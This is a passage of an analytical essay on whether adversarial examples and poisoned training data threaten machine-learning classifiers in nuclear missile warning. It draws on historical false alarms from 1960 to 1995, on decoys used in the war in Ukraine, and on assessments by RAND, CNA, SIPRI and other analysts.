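The two official histories differ on the details. Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Defense Command study, writes that the Moon crossed the lower fan and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, mention echoes in only one fan. Ray's timing looks doubtful, because the Moon climbs no faster than about 3.5 degrees an hour so close to the North Pole. It should have needed at least an hour to get from one fan to the other,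 which a missile would do in minutes.

According to both official histories, NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impact points. In a popular account, *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, a figure that neither official history gives.

A learned classifier would probably have done no better that week. The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarises it, required the designers to reject meteors and atmospheric effects but did not mention the Moon. Developers who collected training data from the same list would have left the Moon out too, and a classifier can assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in its training data. A few weeks of recordings would have fixed that, but it was easier for the engineers to stop lunar echoes from reaching the computer.

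More false alarms followed, first from vehicles and test equipment near the antennas and then from satellites and their fragments. Engineers corrected each cause after it had appeared, much as they would have if they had been retraining a classifier.

The check that worked in 1960 can also fail. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a submarine-launched missile with a predicted impact. The Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. The rocket body was coming down, so a predicted impact could not distinguish it from a weapon.

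### Sunlight on cloud, 1983

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched American missile fields from orbits that rose to about 32,000 kilometres over northern Europe. From there they saw the fields at the edge of the Earth, a grazing view the designers chose to prevent false alarms. A rising missile would appear against black space, and sunlight reflected from low cloud would pass through a lot of air, which absorbs the infrared wavelengths the satellites probably used.

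Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) infer in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds over Malmstrom acted as mirrors, reflecting most of the sunlight in one direction instead of scattering it in all directions as ordinary cloud does. The clouds were also above much of the air that would have absorbed the light. As a result, the viewing geometry that was meant to keep sunlight out of the sensor let in a burst of it.

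The software reported one launch, then four more as other clouds caught the light. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite command centre, had to tell the next headquarters whether the attack was real. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

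Petrov would not confirm the attack without corroboration, and none came. The crew could see the satellite sensor's picture as well as the computer's output, and the picture did not show a launch. Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend that to about 30, so waiting for radar confirmation would have used up all the extra time. Petrov reported the alarm as false.

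Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists Petrov's other reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and the new system had given false alarms before. These were judgements about what was plausible, and an adversary could plan around them by trying to fake an attack with hundreds of missiles or by opening a real one with five.

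The mirror explanation is an inference, but later events support it. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a geostationary satellite as a backup. It viewed the missile fields from a quite different angle, so sunlight could not interfere with both views at once. An official commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

Analysts disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war. Forden and colleagues called it "all but disastrous" in 2000, but Podvig, one of those colleagues, now considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". False alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and no evidence suggests that anyone there was preparing to act on this one. At that stage, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then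 normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before sending the order itself. Podvig's later account is more convincing because it pays more attention to how the command system worked.

The Oko software was already an automatic classifier, though not a learned one. A learned classifier might not have done better in 1983, because the military had accepted the system only in December 1982 and had not yet operated it through an autumn equinox. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. If so, the training data would have contained no examples of the glint, which resembled a plume in the wavelengths the designers had chosen to make plumes stand out.

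Motion was a better clue than brightness for telling missiles from natural glare. Processing for the American Defense Support Program satellites compared the reading for each area of about one square kilometre with readings taken ten seconds earlier and later. In that time a missile has usually moved into another area, while most natural glare has hardly moved. A classifier could learn this difference from examples, but a programmer could also write a simple rule to detect it.

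A learned classifier would have had a better chance in later years, because the Soviet satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground. Forden and colleagues call the resulting record of natural backgrounds enviable. The American satellites sent down only about half a percent of their raw data.

A better classifier could also have made the night more dangerous. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the system was unreliable, and Podvig thinks such doubts helped Soviet crews in general. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. An officer whose software had been right for years would have had less reason to question it, and so would have needed the sensor's picture even more than Petrov did.

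### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk correctly detected a large rocket in flight, so the failure was, in Strategic Command's terms, one of discrimination rather than detection.

The rocket resembled an American Trident missile in several ways. Its first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The burnt-out third stage then coasted into view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage climbed like a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar height. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that these similarities triggered an automatic alarm.

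The rocket was flying away from Russia, which should have been reassuring, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile carrying several warheads could have set off a pattern of nuclear explosions at high altitude there, blinding the Russian radars before a larger attack.

Russia's satellites were watching those fields and detected no launches. This was only a partial check by a second kind of sensor, because the satellites could not watch the oceans from which submarines would fire Tridents. The Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew.

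Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* collects conflicting accounts of the danger, including an American expert's claim in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost started by mistake. Much of the drama comes from President Boris Yeltsin's statement, the day after the launch, that he had used the "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for authorising nuclear forces. Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm this, but did find some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin that day.

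No classifier can separate two objects that produce the same measurements. If the radar's data fitted a Trident, a well-trained classifier would have classified the rocket as one. Training data from earlier Andøya launches would not have helped much, because this rocket was significantly larger than any launched there before. Adding the launch site as a feature might have produced the right answer, but the classifier would have learned to treat any launch from Andøya as harmless. Delivering Norway's notice to the radar crew would have been simpler and safer, and Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

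### From accident to attack

These accidents show that harmless things can produce signals that closely resemble those of an attack. Less dramatic resemblances are common. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between American command posts in the 18 months to June 1980, each prompted by a sensor detection or a change to the sensors. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and two of those involved sensor detections: the falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch in March 1980 in which one missile's predicted impact area looked unusual.

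These accidents do not show that an adversary could produce such a signal on demand. An attacker cannot control the Moon's position. An attacker could have calculated when the Sun, a satellite and a missile field would line up, but could not have put the right clouds over Montana. A country with a large enough rocket could repeat something like the 1995 launch, but that would be ordinary deception and would not require an adversarial example. Operators also correct a weakness once an accident has exposed it, so the same trick would probably not work later.

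Past accidents could also make the danger of a deliberate attack look smaller than it is. The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 each got past one layer of the system but were caught at another. An attacker, unlike an accident, might look for a combination of errors that would defeat every check, and might wait for a crisis to use it.

The history is also lopsided because missed launches, unlike false alarms, may not draw attention. A rare figure for missed launches comes from an American system that bounced radio signals between the ground and the upper atmosphere across the Soviet Union and China. Wainstein and colleagues report that in 1966 and 1967, before the system entered service, it detected 198 of 210 Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles. The Americans knew it had missed the other 12, or nearly 6%, only because they had another way of counting the launches.

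Writing for the Pentagon in 1975, Wainstein and colleagues accepted that someone could have "deliberately spoofed" the Arctic radars. They thought such interference would be a poor way to achieve surprise, at least if the crew noticed it, because commanders could treat it as a possible sign of attack.

### Deception in the war in Ukraine

Radar images of Crimea from Sentinel-1, a European civilian satellite programme, show bright lines near Sevastopol on 23 and 24 November 2023, forming a rectangle several tens of kilometres across. Universe Magazine's *Strange electromagnetic interference was detected over Crimea* (2023) explains that something on the ground was transmitting on the satellite's frequency, though experts were unsure what. Naval News' *Russia’s Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* (2023) interprets the lines as Russian jamming. Ships in the area were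 also reporting their position as Sevastopol's airport, probably a side effect of satellite-navigation jamming.

The radar interference may not have been deliberate. Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* considers a Russian air-defence radar as a possible source, and such a radar could disturb the images in normal operation. Janes has shown that Sweden's coastal surveillance radars also show up in most Sentinel-1 images. Staff at the European Space Agency told Armada International that filtering removes some of the interference and that the rest does not endanger the satellites' main mission.

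None of these accounts mentions a classifier. The interference spoiled the image for people and programs alike, and anyone looking at it could see something was wrong. The episode does show that a ground transmitter can affect a radar satellite's data without access to the defender's computers.

Radar reflectors are closer to deception in the usual sense. In late June 2022, Russia moored two barges covered in them beside the Kerch Bridge between Crimea and Russia. H I Sutton's *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea* (2022) reports that the Black Sea Fleet normally used the barges as targets, but that they now seemed meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* describes similar reflectors beside other bridges and reports that their placement made them unlikely to be navigation aids.

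The barges at Kerch were gone by 10 September. In his follow-up, *Russia Removes 2 Radar Decoys Protecting Kerch Bridge*, Sutton judges that the effort was in vain because Ukraine's HIMARS rockets and other systems did not use radar to find their targets. If that is right, Russia built a decoy for a sensor that its enemy was not using. Someone designing an adversarial example for a secret warning classifier would similarly risk targeting something the system does not use.

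The case most like an attack on a classifier is the fake fighter jets that satellite images showed painted on the ground at Russian airfields. In *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), from the Royal United Services Institute in London, the institute's air-power expert Justin Bronk said the likely aim was to draw attack drones away from real aircraft. He was referring to drones with simple cameras that recognise the shape of an aircraft.

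People who looked at the satellite images could tell that the jets were painted, but a drone's software might have been fooled. Bronk only inferred the paint's purpose and did not say that the paint had worked. Simple shape recognition may not involve a trained classifier, and painting an aircraft's outline requires no knowledge of any particular model. Even if the paint worked, it would be a crude decoy that happened to fool a simple recogniser.

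### Why a confirmed attack would be hard to find

None of these incidents is a confirmed adversarial example against a military sensor. In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a 2022 position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Wendt found "little evidence of open attacks" exploiting most weaknesses of machine learning. A footnote lists some exceptions: two entries in public databases of software vulnerabilities and a theft of almost $250,000 using a faked recording of a chief executive's voice. The recording deceived a person, not a classifier, and Wendt puts such frauds in a separate category called misuse.

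Wendt expected attacks to become common soon and compared the situation to the early years of computer security and email spam, when attackers regularly beat new defences. The comparison may not suit missile warning, because spammers can send millions of messages and see which ones get through, while someone attacking a warning classifier gets few attempts and little feedback. The paper is also nearly five years old, so it isn't evidence of how common attacks are now.

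Secrecy makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. A government that fooled a rival's sensor would want to keep the method working, and the rival would not want to reveal the weakness. The victim might not know it had been attacked, since a successful attack could look like sensor noise or an ordinary software error. Wendt also describes attacks that corrupt a classifier's training data, which could leave no unusual signal in the sensor when the error occurs.

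As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that such an attack has already happened. If an attack had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of public reports should lower the estimate only to about 18%. If it had a 90% chance, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 2%.

Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, even though almost no documents are available. Such incidents therefore tend to become public, but this can take years. Podvig's source for the commission's finding on the 1983 alarm is a Russian journal article from 1993. The FORGE software, which its contractor says uses machine learning throughout, entered service in September 2025, so any serious false alarms it has produced may not be public yet.

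## How analysts judge the danger

Analysts disagree about how much adversarial examples threaten military systems, partly because they rely on different evidence. A RAND team ran its own attacks and one author simulated a battle, while most of the others drew on published research, interviews or workshops.

### RAND's verdict and its scope

Zhang and colleagues at RAND reach the most reassuring judgement, that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects "pose less risk" to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge, the attacker often has no practical way to deliver them, and simpler methods are often cheaper and work better. The team reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and suspects that some published results were "cherry-picked".

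The RAND verdict has the advantage of being based on experiments, but these involved a fictional search for a valuable enemy asset using aerial cameras, ground-imaging radar and intercepted speech. They didn't test missile warning. The team left false detections for later work, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. It also didn't study how an attacker might get into the defender's network. The verdict therefore covers only an attacker who tries to hide something without access to the defender's computers.

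Even for hiding, the findings vary by sensor. Zhang and colleagues see no added weakness in radar imaging that anyone would exploit, but they warn that attacks on speech software "could be approaching operational relevance". They cite one method whose altered recordings fooled unfamiliar models 34% to 68% of the time. It isn't clear whether missile warning is more like radar imaging or speech. A warning satellite observes a distant scene, as RAND's drone did, but its classifier may work on a sequence of measurements, which is closer to sound.

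RAND argues that an attack works only until the defender discovers it. The argument draws on the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and the side that adapted faster gained an advantage. This is a good reason for confidence in a surveillance system that operates throughout a long war, but a weaker reason for confidence in strategic warning, where a single error could do damage before anyone had time to retrain the classifier.

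### The case for concern

David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, argues nearly the opposite in IEEE Spectrum. A military cannot count on avoiding adversarial examples, because its opponents have the time, energy and ability to build them, whereas a civilian developer might hope its cars never meet any, since carefully placed tape on a stop sign is unlikely to appear by chance. Danks thinks the attacks need not be destabilising if people work alongside the software, because adversarial examples hardly ever fool people, but he worries about software that sorts intelligence before anyone looks at it. Even if a government leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, such software could shape what they believe is happening.

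Danks doubts that requiring software to show the reasons for its conclusions would be a sufficient remedy. Allowing only models that can do this might limit performance, sensors that process their own data might not keep the original image, and officials might have no time to examine the evidence.

The attacks that Danks cites fooled classifiers of ordinary images, game-playing programs and self-driving cars. None involved a warning sensor, and he extends the results to nuclear intelligence by argument. He also argues that these attacks differ from older kinds of deception, because no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle. That is true of photographs, but a distant exhaust plume may fill only a few pixels, and a track may reach the crew as a list of speeds and altitudes. An altered version of either would not look absurd to a person. The results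 from everyday images are therefore a weak guide to the threat, and they give equally weak support to Danks's assumption that people would notice an attack.

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) applies the argument to early warning. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and sensor fusion, partly to eliminate false detections. Tamburrini objects that launch data are scarce and that a statistical classifier will always make some mistakes. He also cites an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to change the light falling on a stop sign, and a classifier then labelled it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

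The stop-sign attack was physical, so it is better evidence than a change to an image file. But Tamburrini claims only that such work will "pave the way" to attacks on warning systems and that "one cannot exclude" catastrophic errors. These modest claims about what is possible give no reason to think that anyone could do to an infrared sensor in orbit what the researchers did to a street sign.

Tamburrini adds that no patch exists for such attacks, because they exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning. This is compatible with RAND's confidence in retraining, because retraining can remove one adversarial example and leave others.

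The two sides share some evidence. Danks, Tamburrini and the RAND team all mention a 2018 experiment in which a pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made a classifier label it a rifle. Danks describes the trick as "pixel-level changes", which understates it, because the turtle was a physical object. Danks and Tamburrini treat the turtle as a sign of what could happen to military systems, while the RAND team took such results as a reason to run its own outdoor trial. The two sides disagree about how far the result extends, and an outdoor trial is stronger evidence on that question than an analogy.

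Jingjie He's article *The emerging AI battlespace* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) considers satellite imagery used for arms control and distinguishes four threats: corrupting a model's training data, altering the inputs it classifies, extracting its secret training data, and copying the model by querying it repeatedly. In the article's closest scenario to missile warning, adversarial camouflage could "theoretically" create decoys, and the resulting false alarms might overwhelm a system that tracks moving objects.

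The word "theoretically" is accurate. Jingjie He's article cites tests on satellite photographs by Czaja and colleagues, tests on parked cars by Du and colleagues, and reports of the radar interference over Crimea, but none of these involved a decoy that made a satellite system report a moving target. The article draws on the same studies as other warnings, so it adds a useful classification of threats but little independent evidence that they are serious.

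### A battle with an assumed attack

The most dramatic numbers come from a wargame in Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, which used commercial software to simulate an air attack on an airfield. A drone had to find the target before fighters could bomb it. The airfield carried an adversarial example in one version but not in the other.

| Result for the attacking side | No adversarial example | Adversarial example |
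|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of mission | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Target destroyed | Attack abandoned |

Chen represented the adversarial attack by lowering a detection factor from 1, at which the drone could fully detect and identify the target, to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The software therefore did not test whether an adversarial example could fool a classifier. Camouflage netting or smoke that lowered the factor by the same amount would presumably have produced the same result. Chen also reports only one set of results for each version, so the table does not show how much the outcome would vary between runs.

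The wargame illustrates how an attack can succeed without hiding anything permanently. The drone eventually identified the airfield from about three nautical miles away, but by then it was so close that the defenders shot it down. A six-minute delay in missile warning could be serious, because it would use up about a quarter of the 25 minutes, at most, that leaders have. But the six minutes in the wargame follow from the detection factor Chen chose, so they can't be used to estimate how long an adversarial example would delay a real warning.

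### Risks weighed against benefits

Other analysts ask whether AI would make nuclear operations safer overall. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation, studied this for the US State Department in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023). They reviewed published work, drew up a hypothetical set of AI-equipped nuclear forces for about 2035, and held two day-long workshops with specialists. They conclude that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on how governments use it.

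McDonnell and colleagues devote a small part of their analysis to deliberate manipulation. They argue that AI could give an adversary new ways to attack, and that tampering with a warning system's training data could "plausibly" lead a national leader to escalate. This example is hypothetical, and they don't discuss inputs crafted to fool a sensor's classifier.

Another of their examples, which they present as a malfunction, may be closer to a realistic attack. A headquarters loses contact with several early-warning sensors, and the software wrongly reports that an attack is probably the cause. An adversary could cause the same error by cutting the communications, without knowing anything about the software. That would be ordinary interference, though a badly trained program would make its effects worse.

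McDonnell and colleagues think that AI could give leaders more time by detecting attack preparations earlier and processing warnings faster. They estimate that carrying out an order takes 5 to 15 minutes of a missile's half-hour flight, which leaves 15 to 25 minutes for everything else. Saving three minutes would extend that time by 12% to 20%. They also warn that rival governments would use AI to act faster too, which could cancel the gain.

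Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer consider military AI outside nuclear forces in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They write that machine-learning systems are particularly susceptible to attacks that could cause critical errors in assessing threats. This is a policy argument, not an experimental finding. Like Hayes, they worry about equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, including the American warning satellites. Deceiving a regional warning system could therefore have nuclear consequences.

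Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They list greater confidence in warnings among the main opportunities AI offers. They also discuss an attack route that the other analysts largely overlook, in which an adversary uses personal data and AI-written messages to deceive, harass or blackmail the people responsible for nuclear security. An adversary who could mislead the crew might not need to fool the classifier. The interviews show what specialists worry about but can't establish how likely any of it is, and the interviewees did not reach a consensus.

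### Does machine learning add a weakness?

Danks and Tamburrini compare the classifier with a person. They describe errors that a person would not make, so by that standard machine learning adds a weakness. Zhang and colleagues instead compare an adversarial example with the attacker's other options, such as jamming and decoys.

Comparing an adversarial attack with an adversary's other options is a better way to predict what the adversary will do. By that standard, machine learning adds little for someone faking a launch, but it gives someone hiding a launch a new weakness to exploit if a learned filter removes tracks before the crew sees them.

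McDonnell and colleagues raise the case of tampering with training data. This would also be a new weakness, since conventional software has no training data to corrupt. But an intruder who could reach the data might also be able to alter conventional software. How much danger machine learning adds would depend on whether the defender protects its training data as carefully as its code.

### Would a person catch the error in time?

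Tamburrini responds to a commission that wanted AI to assist with warning while people kept the authority to use nuclear weapons. Shaw and colleagues report a concern that keeping a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not sufficient, because technology can corrupt the information that person relies on.

Tamburrini argues that checking the software's answer could use up the time the software saved. If a program cut the assessment of an event from four minutes to one, a careful three-minute check would cancel the gain. This argument applies only to the few events that look like attacks, for which time matters most, because the program is meant to spare people from checking the thousands of false tracks it dismisses.

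The analysts also worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence. Tamburrini says that it has led to civilian and military accidents but gives no figures. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the bias in a laboratory experiment where students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

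Those two kinds of error correspond roughly to a missed launch and a false alarm. But the students were not trained crews, and nobody had designed the computer's mistakes to look convincing. Warning crews also work in teams. If two people each had a 65% chance of accepting a false alarm and judged it independently, both would accept it 42% of the time. People looking at the same display are unlikely to judge independently, so a second reviewer would probably help less than that. A second sensor would help more. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had both the satellite's picture and a good reason to distrust the computer.

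McDonnell and colleagues add that people can also trust AI too little and reject a correct warning. They expect operators who use AI for years to lose the habit of questioning it and some of the skill needed to do the work themselves. A crew that rarely sees the software make a mistake would get little practice at spotting mistakes.

People may not notice a launch that the classifier has dismissed, whereas a false alarm at least draws their attention. In RAND's hypothetical operation, people review only positive detections, and Zhang and colleagues say that the time needed to discover an attack depends on luck, statistical alerts and the frequency of spot checks. By the Space Force's figures, its filter would reject about 5,200 tracks a month. If a crew checked a random 5% of them, or 260 tracks, a single hidden launch would have a 95% chance of escaping review. Checking half would give the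 crew a 50% chance of catching it but lose half of the labour saved.

Spot checks work better against repeated attacks. If a government disguised ten missile tests, a 5% spot check would have a 40% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise the launch, perhaps days afterwards. Recognising it then could lead to a better classifier, but would be no use as a warning.

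### Would a rare success matter enough?

Tamburrini argues that even very rare errors in nuclear warning could have "existential implications", because a false alarm might lead to an unjustified nuclear strike. The RAND team did not study false alarms or nuclear decisions, so its verdict does not rule out this risk. An attack that is impractical for hiding a jeep might still deserve attention if one success could start a nuclear war.

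However, an ordinary false alarm could also start a nuclear war, so the harm of such a war is the same with or without a classifier and does not settle whether to use one. Suppose that without machine learning there is a 1% chance each year that an accidental false alarm reaches national leaders, and that a classifier halves it. The classifier makes a false alarm less likely overall as long as attacks on it add less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance.

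An attacker could change this balance by waiting for a crisis. If leaders were ten times as likely to act on a false alarm timed to a crisis as on an accidental one, the break-even point would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, or one successful attack in 2,000 years. Attacks could then outweigh the classifier's benefit even if they were far rarer than the accidents it prevents.

No public estimate of the real figures appears to exist. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking, for each system, whether an adversary wants to interfere with it, what that adversary could plausibly do, and what the attempt and the available defences would each cost. Outsiders can judge motives to some extent, but for a missile-warning classifier the other answers depend on its design, its training data and what happens to the tracks it rejects, which only people with access to the system can examine.
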